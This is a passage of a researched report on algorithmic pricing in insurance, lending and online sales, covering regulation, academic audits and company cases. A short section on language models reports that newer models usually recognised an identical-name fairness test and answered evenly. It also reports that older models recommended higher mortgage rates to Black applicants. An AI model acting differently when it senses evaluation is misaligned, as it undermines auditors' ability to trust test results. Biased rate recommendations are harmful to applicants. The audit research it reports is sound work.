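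Another objection is that insurers may have kept prices down by offering less cover. The comparison site Gocompare reported that the number of basic "essentials" car policies had almost tripled since January 2022. The evaluation found no fall in the share of policies that included features such as windscreen cover or legal services, but a quarter of the sampled firms sold no essentials policies, so the sample may have missed the change. Compulsory excesses, the part of a claim that customers must pay themselves, rose in motor insurance. Cover limits rose for most home customers, and average payouts were stable until 2023, though many later claims had not yet been settled. Rising household costs could have increased demand for basic policies even without the rule.

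Insurers could also use new products to get round the rule. A company might launch a brand with low prices, attract customers and then raise the price for everyone who buys or renews under that brand, which the FCA calls brand cycling. New customers then go elsewhere, perhaps to the company's next cheap brand, while inattentive existing customers stay and pay more. Each brand charges new and renewing customers the same, so comparing those two prices would not reveal brand cycling. The practice resembles product phoenixing in Australian health insurance, except that the new product is the cheaper one. The FCA says it has to judge such strategies case by case.

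### The Irish rule and the European statement

Ireland banned price walking in home and car insurance from July 2022 but let insurers keep discounts for new customers. From the second renewal on, an insurer may charge no more than it would charge an equivalent customer renewing for the first time. It could sell a first policy for €300 and renew it for €350, but could not then raise the price to €400 just because the customer had stayed. Under the British rule, an insurer that would charge a new customer £300 could charge no more than £300 at the first renewal.

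The Central Bank of Ireland's *Review of Differential Pricing Regulations in the Private Car and Home Insurance* (2023) compares premiums with the technical price, which reflects expected claims and other costs. From 2017 to 2019, home customers at their first renewal paid 102 per cent of the technical price on average, and those who had stayed for nine years or more paid 135 per cent. In the last quarter of 2022 they paid 99 and 108 per cent, so the gap fell from 33 to 9 percentage points. In car insurance the gap fell from 16 points to 1.

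These figures are easier to interpret than the British price gaps because they account for differences in cost. But the later data cover only one quarter, and the review had no comparison group. New customers for home insurance still paid only 90 per cent of the technical price, so people who switched could get a discount and those who stayed faced an increase at the first renewal. The share of customers who switched rose from 18.3 per cent in the first half of 2022 to 21.1 per cent in the second, though the central bank warns that the rise could be seasonal.

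The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national supervisors in the EU, issued less exact guidance in 2023. Its *Supervisory statement on differential pricing practices in non-life insurance lines of business* covers all non-life insurance, not only home and car policies. It sets no price limit, but explains how national supervisors should apply insurers' existing duty to treat customers honestly and fairly. Insurers breach that duty if they repeatedly raise a customer's renewal price because the customer is unlikely to shop around or is insensitive to price. They also breach it if they attract people with a very low first price and then impose sudden, repeated increases unrelated to risk or cost.

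Under EIOPA's statement, as in Ireland, insurers may still offer discounts to new customers. EIOPA also warns that behavioural data may correlate with protected attributes. But to act on the statement, a supervisor has to establish why a premium rose, as US regulators do under their bans on price optimisation.

Most respondents to the consultation welcomed the statement, but some questioned its legal basis, according to EIOPA's *Feedback Statement* (2023). The industry federation Insurance Europe objected that supervisors would be interfering in commercial pricing decisions, as Mondaq's *Insurance Europe response to EIOPA consultation on differential pricing* reports. EIOPA says in the final version that the statement does not interfere directly with pricing, but an insurer that profits from price walking would have to change its prices to comply.

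## Loan rates set by algorithm

Like insurers, lenders face different costs for different customers, because some borrowers do not repay. An interest rate has to cover that expected loss as well as the cost of raising the money and running the business. Charging riskier borrowers more is equivalent to risk classification in insurance, and price discrimination can enter through any markup above these costs. Outsiders rarely see all the data behind a lender's estimate of risk, so they usually cannot tell how much of a high rate reflects risk. US mortgages are an exception, because many lenders pay a known fee to pass on the risk of default.

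### Mortgages that carry no default risk for the lender

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy most standard US mortgages from lenders and guarantee investors against default. They charge the lender a fee, set by a 72-cell table, that depends only on the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value). Suppose two people with the same credit score each borrow 80 per cent of a home's value in the same month, and one pays 4.50 per cent interest and the other 4.58. Even if the second borrower is more likely to default, that cannot explain the higher rate, because the lender pays the same fee for both loans and would not bear the loss if either borrower defaulted.

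*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019) compared rates within these cells for about 3.6 million 30-year loans issued between 2009 and 2015. Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more than other borrowers on loans to buy a home and 3.6 basis points more when refinancing. On the average loan of $234,000, the gap costs about $185 a year for a home purchase and about $84 a year for a refinancing.

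Lenders still bear a small risk because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can make them buy back a loan with false or missing paperwork, but such buybacks became rare after 2008. Differences in lenders' overheads are unlikely to explain the gap, because it remained when the researchers compared borrowers who used the same lender in the same county.

A more serious objection is that the interest rate is only part of a mortgage's price. Borrowers can pay "discount points", an upfront fee, in return for a lower rate. If white borrowers do this more often, they will have lower rates even when lenders offer everyone the same combinations of rates and points. Bhutta and Hizmo (2021) argued that this may explain apparent gaps in rates on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency that serves many buyers with small deposits. Zhang and Willen (2021) replied that the gaps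 arise partly because lenders offer different combinations to different borrowers. Bartlett and colleagues also examined points and kept their conclusion.

### Online lenders compared with traditional ones

The 2019 version of the paper reported that online lenders discriminated about 40 per cent less than lenders in general. Their rate gaps for Black and Latino borrowers were 5.3 basis points on purchase loans and 2.0 on refinancing. In the version published in 2022, Bartlett and colleagues instead conclude that online lenders' gaps were similar to those of other lenders on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The gaps were smaller online only for FHA loans issued from 2009 to 2015 and for FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. The 2022 version also lowered the estimate of the total cost to Black and Latino borrowers from $765 million a year to over $450 million.

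The comparison is imprecise because online lenders issued only about 4 per cent of the loans in the 2019 sample. It is also an imperfect test of algorithms against people. By 2018, 45 per cent of the largest mortgage lenders let customers complete the whole process online, so many "traditional" lenders used algorithms too.

Automation may reduce racial gaps in loan approvals more than in prices. In the 2019 version, traditional lenders rejected Black and Latino applicants about 6 per cent more often than similar applicants, while online lenders did not. The researchers called this result preliminary because they had to use neighbourhood figures in place of applicants' own credit scores. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* finds that minority applicants have less access to loans than otherwise identical white applicants, even with the same bank and loan officer, while differences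 in cost are close to zero. Where lenders used automated underwriting, the gap in access was smaller and the gap in cost slightly larger. This is a correlation that automation may not explain, because lenders choose which loans to automate.

That pattern makes commercial sense. A lender loses money when a loan officer turns away an applicant whom Fannie Mae would accept, so an algorithm designed to maximise profit will not reject that applicant. But it can still charge more to people who will pay it, because doing so raises profit.

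### Who gains from a better default model

Where lenders bear the risk, a more accurate model changes what each borrower pays. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used US mortgage data to compare each borrower's predicted risk of default under a standard regression and a machine-learning model. Neither model used the borrower's ethnicity. The machine-learning model was less likely to lower the predicted risk for Black and Hispanic borrowers than for white and Asian borrowers. In a simple simulation of a competitive credit market, machine learning widened the differences in interest rates between ethnic groups and within them.

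One possible reason is that the new model infers ethnicity from the permitted variables, as the health insurer's model inferred sex from smoking. Another is that it fits the relation between those variables and default more closely, which can hurt a group even if the model infers nothing about ethnicity.

An example shows how closer fitting can do this. Suppose equal numbers of borrowers have low, medium and high credit scores, and their default rates are 12, 3 and 3 per cent respectively. A straight line fitted to these rates predicts 10.5, 6 and 1.5 per cent, while a flexible model predicts the true rates. Switching to the flexible model helps borrowers with medium scores, whose predicted risk falls from 6 to 3 per cent, and hurts those with low scores, whose predicted risk rises from 10.5 to 12 per cent. If one ethnic group has more low scores, it loses on average, even though default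 depends only on the score.

To test whether machine learning was more accurate mainly because it inferred borrowers' ethnicity or because it fit the data more flexibly, Fuster and colleagues also gave the models each borrower's ethnicity. A model that has this information gains nothing by inferring it, so if inference were the main reason, adding ethnicity to the standard regression should have closed most of the accuracy gap with machine learning. It closed little of the gap, and the researchers attribute the changes in rates primarily to the more flexible fit.

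The correction for proxies described earlier would therefore have a limited effect here, because it would remove only the part of a rate that comes from guessing ethnicity, and most of the change came from other sources. The result also comes from a simulation using loans that lenders had already approved, so it cannot show what happened to applicants whom a new model might have accepted or refused.

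### A lender whose model favoured Black borrowers

Leaving ethnicity out can also lower a group's rates. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) obtained the records of a large US online platform that approves and prices personal loans without human intervention. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, they examined how much profit each group of borrowers had produced on 79,251 three-year loans issued in 2019.

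A lender that estimates risk correctly should earn about the same return from every group. Suppose it expects to lose 5 per cent a year on a group's loans and sets rates to earn 8 per cent after losses. If it loses 6 per cent, it earns only about 7, and the group has paid less than its risk would justify. Comparing default rates between groups would not reveal this, because a group that defaults more often can still pay a rate that fully reflects its higher risk.

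Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3 and 8.8 per cent a year, and loans to Black borrowers 7.7 per cent. Loans to women returned 9.1 per cent and loans to men 8.3. Deliberate discounts do not explain the lower returns on loans to Black and male borrowers, because the platform aimed to earn more on riskier loans and its target returns for these two groups were among the highest. A model that Coots and colleagues trained on the platform's data underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. Adding race and gender to the model removed these errors, but US law forbids lenders to use them, and using them would also raise rates for Black borrowers.

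Women have the clearest complaint because the model could not distinguish them from men with similar records, so they paid more than their repayments warranted. The platform estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses, and their gender from their first names, which makes the differences between groups less clear. Most repayments were made during the pandemic, when relief programmes changed who defaulted, so returns might differ in an ordinary period.

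### Phones, email addresses and typing

Lenders have also looked for data beyond credit records, partly to assess people who have none. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2020) studied more than 250,000 purchases from a German online furniture shop that sent goods first and let customers pay within two weeks. For each order, the shop recorded details such as the customer's device and email provider, the time of purchase and how the customer typed. The researchers checked which customers failed to pay.

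Customers with Android phones defaulted more often than those with iPhones. The difference in default rates was as large as the difference between customers with a median credit bureau score and those at the 80th percentile. People who typed their name and address entirely in lower case were more than twice as likely to default as others. Those who mistyped their email address defaulted even more often. Customers of T-Online, a German internet provider that charges for its service, defaulted less often than users of the free services Yahoo and Hotmail.

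Given a random customer who defaulted and a random one who paid, the credit bureau score correctly identified the defaulter 68.3 per cent of the time, these digital traces 69.6 per cent, and the two together 73.6 per cent. The combination did better than either alone, so the traces must contain information the bureau did not have. The traces also predicted default among customers without a credit score.

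Some of these digital traces are probably proxies for income, because an iPhone costs more than most Android phones. Others may reflect care or impulsiveness. Both kinds would predict default, but a customer with a cheap phone and a secure job would look riskier than they were. Customers can also change some of these habits easily. If lenders openly rewarded applicants for using capital letters, careless applicants would soon use them too, and the signal would weaken.

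The shop used the traces to decide who could pay after delivery, and did not charge Android users a higher rate. The study shows that such data predict default, which would give a lender a reason to base rates on them, but it does not document a lender doing so. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson note in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* that the spread of such data in the United States has raised concern that lenders could discriminate unintentionally.

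### The college a borrower attended

Among the unusual variables used in lending models, education is the one for which there is evidence of different prices. Upstart, a US company whose model assesses applicants for partner banks, considered where they had studied. For *Educational Redlining* (2020), the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested quotes for invented applicants who differed only in their college. Each was a 24-year-old analyst in New York who earned $50,000 and wanted to borrow $30,000 over five years. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University. A graduate of New Mexico State University, where many students are Hispanic, would have paid about $1,724 more.

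This audit compared quotes for matched profiles, as the audits of Italian car insurers did, but it had too few quotes to show that graduates of minority-serving colleges generally paid more than their risk warranted.

Upstart called the report misleading and pointed to results it had shared with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules on consumer credit. According to figures the agency published in 2019, Upstart's model approved 27 per cent more applicants than a traditional model and charged average rates 16 per cent lower. These figures are a good argument for the model as a whole, but they do not refute the complaint, because a Howard graduate could still pay more than an identical graduate of another college even if all groups paid less than before.

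Bartlett and colleagues propose a test that would address the complaint. In their example, a lender uses the borrower's high school to set rates because it reveals family wealth, which affects the ability to repay but does not appear in the application. On their reading of US court decisions, this is legitimate if the school correlates with ethnicity only through wealth. If equally wealthy applicants attended different schools because of their ethnicity, the variable would penalise some of them for something other than credit risk. The lender would need data on wealth to check this, and the researchers suggest that regulators make lenders collect it and prove that the variable passes the test.

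After questions from US senators, Upstart changed how it used education and adjusted its treatment of minority-serving colleges. In December 2020 it agreed with the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending. Relman Colfax found that the model approved Black applicants substantially less often than white ones. It then looked for and found an alternative model that would narrow the gap while predicting default nearly as well. Upstart objected to the loss of accuracy, and the two sides still disagreed when the monitoring ended in 2024. Neither the agreement nor the law specified how much accuracy a lender should give up to reduce a disparity.

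In July 2025 Earnest, a company that refinances student loans, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle similar allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general about its underwriting model. The state said the model had used the average default rate of former students at the applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage in approvals and loan terms. It also said Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. Earnest did not admit wrongdoing, but agreed to test its models and report to the state.

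A college's default rate is a coarse proxy for an applicant's own risk of default. Suppose 12 per cent of borrowers from one college default and 4 per cent from another, mainly because graduates of the first earn less. A lender that used these rates would give different scores to two applicants with the same salary, debts and payment record because of what their fellow students earned. A lender that already knows an applicant's salary has less reason to consider the college.

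### Charging more to borrowers who do not compare offers

Lenders can also base rates on applicants' willingness to pay by predicting whether each applicant will accept a given rate, as British insurers did with their conversion models.

Suppose a lender offers one-year loans of $10,000 that each cost it $900 in funding and expected losses. It earns $300 on each loan at 12 per cent interest and $600 at 15 per cent. Among applicants who compare offers, 60 per cent accept the lower rate and 20 per cent the higher, so the expected profit per applicant is $180 at the lower rate and $120 at the higher. Among those who do not compare, 70 per cent accept the lower rate and 60 per cent the higher, so the expected profits are $210 and $360. The lender therefore earns most by quoting the first group 12 per cent and the second 15 per cent, although both groups carry the same risk.

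In lending, the price itself affects the cost, which is mostly not true of insurance. A higher rate means larger repayments, which some borrowers will miss. It also drives away applicants with better offers elsewhere, who tend to be the safest. If the higher rate raises losses on the second group by $200 per loan, the expected profit at 15 per cent falls from $360 to $240. This is still more than $210, but a somewhat larger rise in defaults would make the higher rate less profitable than the lower one. Lenders therefore have less room than insurers to charge more to customers who are insensitive to price, except where someone else bears the losses, as with mortgages sold to Fannie Mae.

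Bartlett and colleagues suspect that this kind of pricing produced the gaps they found. Black and Latino borrowers may compare fewer offers on average, or live where fewer lenders compete. The smaller gap in refinancing fits this explanation, because people who refinance have taken out a mortgage before and are rarely in a hurry. But the researchers did not observe how many offers anyone compared, and both loan officers and algorithms can price this way.

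Such a model can produce a gap in rates between ethnic groups without any data on ethnicity. If 60 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another do not compare offers, the lender in the example quotes the first group an average of 13.8 per cent and the second an average of 12.9 per cent, a difference of 90 basis points.

### Language models asked to set a rate

A lender's usual model is trained on past loans to do a narrow task, whereas a large language model is trained on vast amounts of text, which may include biased statements about borrowers as well as the laws that forbid discrimination. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) tested how such a model would treat mortgage applicants who were identical except for race. They did not expect lenders to use an off-the-shelf model for mortgage decisions, but regarded these as a demanding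 test because the rules are strict.

In one study, researchers took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, describing the applicant as Black or white and giving a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, whether to approve the loan and what rate to offer. It recommended rates averaging 35 basis points higher for Black applicants than for white ones, equivalent to lowering the credit score by 22 to 30 points, depending on the calculation. For applicants with a score of about 654, the gap was 47 basis points, which adds about $35,700 in interest over 30 years on an average loan of $334,000. Eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI showed similar patterns.

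US law bars lenders from giving their models an applicant's race for loan decisions, so indirect signals of race matter more in practice. The table shows how each affected the rates and approvals that GPT-4 Turbo recommended.

| Signal in the application | Change in rate (basis points) | Change in approvals (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated as Black instead of white | +35 | −8.5 |
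| Name that most people perceive as Black instead of white | +10 | −1.3 |
| City with a high instead of a low share of Black residents | +6 | −0.3 (not significant) |

In a further experiment, Bowen and colleagues used 1,000 loans that lenders had issued, with the borrowers' real credit scores. When the prompt did not mention race, they found no significant racial difference in the recommended rates after allowing for credit score, debts and loan-to-value ratio. When the prompt disclosed the borrower's actual race, the model recommended rates 43 basis points higher for Black borrowers. This suggests that the model was reacting to the label rather than inferring race from the financial details. Black and white borrowers fell behind on their payments equally often, so the higher rates did not reflect risk.

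Telling the model to "use no bias" removed the gap in approvals and cut the gap in rates from 35 to 14 basis points. More detail about the loan may help too. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) also tested which mortgage rates several models recommended for applicants who differed only in stated race, and generally found smaller gaps when the prompt included more of that detail.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five much newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They presented twelve consumer credit files under 40 names that signalled race and gender, and asked the models to rate applicants from 1 to 5, to approve or refuse them, and to rank four at a time. They found no statistically significant difference between racial groups in any of the three formats. Being listed first affected an applicant's rank at least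 as much as race did.

When the files in a ranking test were identical apart from the names, the models usually recognised the test and ranked everyone equally, so this result is weak evidence of how they would treat real applicants. When the researchers disguised the test by varying the quality of the files, the models rarely described it as a fairness test, and the researchers still detected no gap, though the disguised lending test could have missed a small penalty.

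Vohra and Ravikiran did not ask for interest rates, so their test does not establish that the newest models treat applicants equally on price, although the models may well do so. Rates can differ even when approvals barely do. In the city experiment with GPT-4 Turbo, for example, rates rose but approvals barely changed. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) measures how strongly a model favours approval over refusal, because a name could shift that margin without changing the decision.

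Small open models, which a lender can run on its own computers, remain less reliable. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 8,373 applications that real lenders had denied. The researchers submitted each application twice, once with the relative income and share of minority residents of the original neighbourhood, and once with those of a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. Three of the models refused the original version significantly more often. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7 per cent of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, but 34.0 per cent of the same applications when they carried the white neighbourhood's figures.

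The fourth, from Mistral, made almost the same decisions for both versions. But when it refused both, it tended to give more reasons for the minority neighbourhood, so that applicant would seem to have more to fix before reapplying. Unlike the instruction to GPT-4 Turbo, instructions to ignore the neighbourhood did not consistently help and sometimes widened the gaps. A lender that wants a model to ignore a neighbourhood's ethnic make-up would do better to leave it out of the prompt.

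### What US credit law required until 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex and other protected attributes in any kind of credit. For decades, regulators and courts applied a disparate impact test under the act. A borrower first had to identify a practice that produced a significant disparity between groups. The lender then had to show that the practice was necessary for a legitimate purpose.

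According to Coots and colleagues, the courts accepted only one such purpose, assessing creditworthiness. In *Miller v. Countrywide Bank* (2008), a federal court in Massachusetts rejected the argument that "market forces" could justify charging African-American borrowers more. A lender could charge price-insensitive customers more, but not if the higher rates fell disproportionately on a protected group. The lender in the example above, whose quotes differed by 90 basis points between groups of equal risk, would have had no defence. Coots and colleagues expected the same principle to apply to algorithms, though no court had yet decided such a case.

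Credit law was stricter on this point than the NCOIL model act for insurance, which forbids a proxy only if the insurer uses it intentionally, because a lender's intention did not matter under disparate impact. But the rule was hard to enforce. Lenders generally may not collect data on race for loans other than mortgages, so borrowers and often the lenders themselves could not see the disparity.

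### The 2026 federal rule and the response

On 13 November 2025 the CFPB proposed to remove disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change, but the agency adopted it as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The final rule was published on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July. The agency maintains that the act never authorised liability for disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not agree.

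Lenders still may not treat applicants differently because of a protected attribute, or deliberately use a neutral variable as a stand-in for one. But a model can infer ethnicity, or charge one group more because its members compare fewer offers, without anyone intending it. Under the new rule, the 90-point difference would not by itself breach the act. Federal credit law has thus moved close to the NCOIL standard for insurance.

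In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission also stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Mortgage borrowers can still bring such claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the act allows them, and an agency cannot overturn that decision. The act does not cover ordinary personal loans, the kind offered by Upstart and the platform in the 2025 audit.

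On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and an association of community developers sued the CFPB in a federal court in Massachusetts. They want to restore the protections that the agency's rule removed or narrowed (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

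States can still apply their own laws, as Massachusetts did against Earnest. New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down in September 2026. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards decisions based on race (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). That concern would be justified if a lender could reduce a disparity only by treating applicants of different races differently. The Upstart monitor's approach suggests that a lender could instead use data on race to choose between models, then apply the same model to every applicant.

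## Personalised prices in online sales

Most of an online seller's customers cost about the same to serve, so a price that depends on who is buying is usually a clearer case of price discrimination than in insurance or lending, where companies can often justify a higher price by a higher risk. Companies rarely let outsiders study how they set such prices, but the US recruitment site ZipRecruiter did in 2015. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) reports the results of the site's tests of individual prices on its business customers.

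### Two experiments at ZipRecruiter

ZipRecruiter matches job seekers with employers. Job seekers use it free, while small employers with a few vacancies paid $99 a month at the time. Before seeing a price, each employer answered questions about its location, its type of business, the job and benefits such as medical cover. The site used the answers to find suitable applicants, so an employer that lied to get a lower price would have received worse matches.

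In the first experiment, in August and September 2015, the site showed each of 7,867 new business customers one of ten prices, from $19 to $399, chosen at random. The researchers could therefore attribute differences in sales to the price. Raising the price from $99 to $199 reduced the share of customers who subscribed by only six percentage points, from 24 to 18 per cent.

Dubé and Misra then used the results to train a model of demand. From an employer's answers *x*, it estimates how much the employer wants the service, *a*(*x*), and how strongly the price affects the decision, *b*(*x*), which is normally negative. The probability that the employer subscribes at price *p* is:

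1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*x*) − *b*(*x*) × *p*))

The answers produced 133 variables, and each could affect both *a* and *b*. To avoid fitting chance patterns, the researchers used the lasso, a form of regression that drops variables that add little to the prediction.

An extra subscriber cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so the most profitable price was the one that brought in the most revenue. Under the markup rule in the first section, a seller with no cost per extra customer should raise its price until the elasticity reaches 1. At $99 the elasticity was 0.33, so the site was charging far too little. The model's estimate of the most profitable single price was $327. The most profitable personalised prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277. ZipRecruiter's managers were unlikely to charge anyone more than $499, so the researchers also calculated the results with that cap.

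The table shows the model's predictions per prospective customer, including those who do not subscribe. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a customer would pay and the actual price.

| Pricing | Share who subscribe | Monthly revenue | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single price of $327 | 12% | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Individual prices, no limit | 12% | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Individual prices up to $499 | 13% | $42.21 | $93.28 |

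Individual prices without a limit raised revenue, and therefore profit, by 19 per cent compared with the best single price. Raising the price for everyone from $99 to $327 increased revenue more, by 55 per cent.

A second experiment, in October and November 2015, tested the predictions on new customers. About a quarter of the small employers saw a price of $99, another quarter saw $249, and the rest saw an individual price of up to $499. Revenue per prospective customer was $22.57 at $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with individual prices, for which the model had predicted $41.05. Individual prices earned 10 per cent more than the single price of $249, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. ZipRecruiter adopted $249 as its base price and kept it for at least five years.

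### Who would gain and who would lose

Without a limit on prices, consumer surplus fell by 25 per cent, and customers lost about three times as much as the company gained. With the $499 limit, consumer surplus fell by 2 per cent, and customers lost less than the company gained. The 2 per cent estimate is more reliable, because about a quarter of the unlimited prices were above $399, the highest price tested in the first experiment.

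Nevertheless, 63 per cent of customers would have paid less, because their individual price was below $327. They tended to be smaller firms with part-time staff, while larger firms that offered generous benefits tended to pay more. Dubé and Misra also calculated two measures of welfare that give more weight to customers with little surplus. Individual prices without a limit raised one by 1 per cent and the other by 39 per cent.

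These gains depend on which price the personalised prices are compared with. No personalised price was below the $99 that ZipRecruiter had charged before the experiments. Personalised prices of up to $499 reduced consumer surplus by 11 per cent compared with the $249 that the company went on to charge.

### What carries over to insurance

An insurer could follow the same steps, since it also asks applicants detailed questions before quoting a price. British insurers' conversion models already predicted who would buy at a given price. ZipRecruiter set its prices using only the answers that customers typed in, so an insurer might not need browsing histories or data from brokers either.

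The 19 per cent gain in profit is weak evidence about insurance. ZipRecruiter could profitably charge one customer $126 and another $499 because serving either cost it nothing extra, and it did not expect rivals to respond. An insurer that expects to spend $500 on a customer loses money at any lower price, and competitors limit how much more it can charge.

Personalised prices may also have different winners and losers in insurance than in online sales. Lower prices could persuade small employers to use ZipRecruiter, but most drivers have to buy insurance anyway. Larger firms paid more at ZipRecruiter, whereas the FCA found that poorer British households with combined home cover paid higher margins.

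### Tutoring prices by zip code

Prices that vary by area can affect ethnic groups differently even if the seller knows nothing about individual customers. The Princeton Review, a US company that prepares students for the SAT university entrance test, asked website visitors for their zip code before quoting a price for online tutoring. In 2015, ProPublica's *Asians Nearly Twice as Likely to Get Higher Price from Princeton Review* reported that the same package cost between $6,600 and $8,400 depending on the zip code. Asians made up 4.9 per cent of the US population but more than 8 per cent of the population in areas with higher prices. According to ProPublica's statistical analysis, *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*, they were 1.8 times as likely as other people to see a higher price.

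People in high-income areas were also more likely to see higher prices, but income did not fully explain the difference. The site quoted the highest price in one zip code in Flushing, New York, where 70.5 per cent of residents were Asian and the median household income was lower than in most areas. The company replied that it charged the same throughout New York City. Its pricing regions were large, sometimes covering several states, and nothing suggests that it tried to infer anyone's ethnicity, so this looks like disparate impact without proxy discrimination.

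It is less clear whether the prices reflected costs. The company said that tutors typically lived near their students and that its prices followed local tutors' rates. The Harvard students who discovered the differences argued in *Price Discrimination in The Princeton Review's Online SAT Tutoring Service* that online tutoring should cost the same everywhere because it draws on the same tutors. Figures for tutors' pay in each region would show how much of the difference was a markup. The company also said that prices depended on the "competitive attributes" of each market, which suggests tutors' pay was not the only reason prices differed.

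### Random prices at Instacart

Instacart, a US grocery delivery platform, showed shoppers different prices for the same item in the same shop. The advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative tested Instacart's prices in September 2025 with Consumer Reports and the media organisation More Perfect Union (*Same Cart Different Price*, 2025). Volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items in their online baskets at the same time and took screenshots, but did not buy anything. Of the 437 who reported prices, 193 sent usable records.

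About 74 per cent of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13 per cent above the lowest. A dozen eggs from one Safeway in Washington, D.C., cost between $3.99 and $4.79. Basket totals varied by about 7 per cent, which Groundwork Collaborative converts into $1,200 a year for a household of four. That figure assumes the household always pays the higher prices, although with random pricing it would sometimes pay the lower ones.

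Shoppers saw different prices for the same product, but age, ethnicity, sex, income and past use of Instacart did not explain who saw higher prices. This fits the company's statement that it assigned shoppers to price tests at random and used no personal data, though a sample of 193 could have missed a small effect.

In December 2025 Instacart ended all tests of item prices and acknowledged that the tests had "missed the mark for some customers". It told Consumer Reports that shops and food brands could still test promotions and discounts on its platform. The company had earlier said that brands may use data on shoppers' behaviour to decide on discounts, so two people could still pay different amounts for the same item.

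The method ZipRecruiter used also starts with random price tests. A seller that records who bought at which price can later train a model to set individual prices. In 2024, Instacart's chief executive described a less personal use to investors, saying that the pricing algorithms helped find product categories in which customers were more sensitive to price.

### Which surveillance-pricing laws are in force

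US lawmakers call it "surveillance pricing" when a seller uses personal data to set individual prices. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since 10 November 2025, allows the practice but requires a notice beside the price that reads "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Companies that omit the notice risk a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. By March 2026, users of food delivery apps could see the notice, according to Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price* (2026). The notice does not include which data the seller used or whether the price went up or down. The law's text, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A*, exempts insurers and financial institutions.

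In June 2026 New York's legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would replace this notice with a ban. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to act on the bill. She had not decided by 19 November. The ban would start 180 days after the bill became law, so it could not apply before 2027. Penalties would rise to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one.

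The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), keeps the full exemption for insurers but narrows the one for lenders. Lenders could use personal data only where they set a price or terms at least partly by assessing creditworthiness. A lender that charged more solely because an applicant was unlikely to compare offers would seem to break the rule. But most loan rates depend partly on credit risk, so a lender that based a rate on both credit risk and the applicant's likelihood of comparing offers could argue that the exemption covered the whole rate.

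The bill would probably not have stopped any of the three companies described above. It protects only people who buy for personal or household use, which leaves out ZipRecruiter's business customers. It lets sellers assess local supply and demand using a location that a customer knowingly provides, which might cover the Princeton Review's use of zip codes. Instacart's tests would be outside the ban if, as the company says, they used no personal data.

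Maryland and Connecticut passed laws earlier in 2026 that ban surveillance pricing by food retailers and delivery services, but not by insurers or lenders. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, also lists New Jersey among the states with bans, but does not say when any of the three state bans takes effect or whether New Jersey exempts insurers and lenders. Seattle's ban became law in October. New York City's council passed one on 12 November, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation, but it was not yet in force on 13 November.

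The Federal Trade Commission has mainly gathered information. In 2024 it ordered eight companies to describe their pricing technology. According to Groundwork Collaborative, the Trump administration later shelved that inquiry. In October 2026 the commission ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. The new orders do not prohibit surveillance pricing.

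### The arguments over a ban

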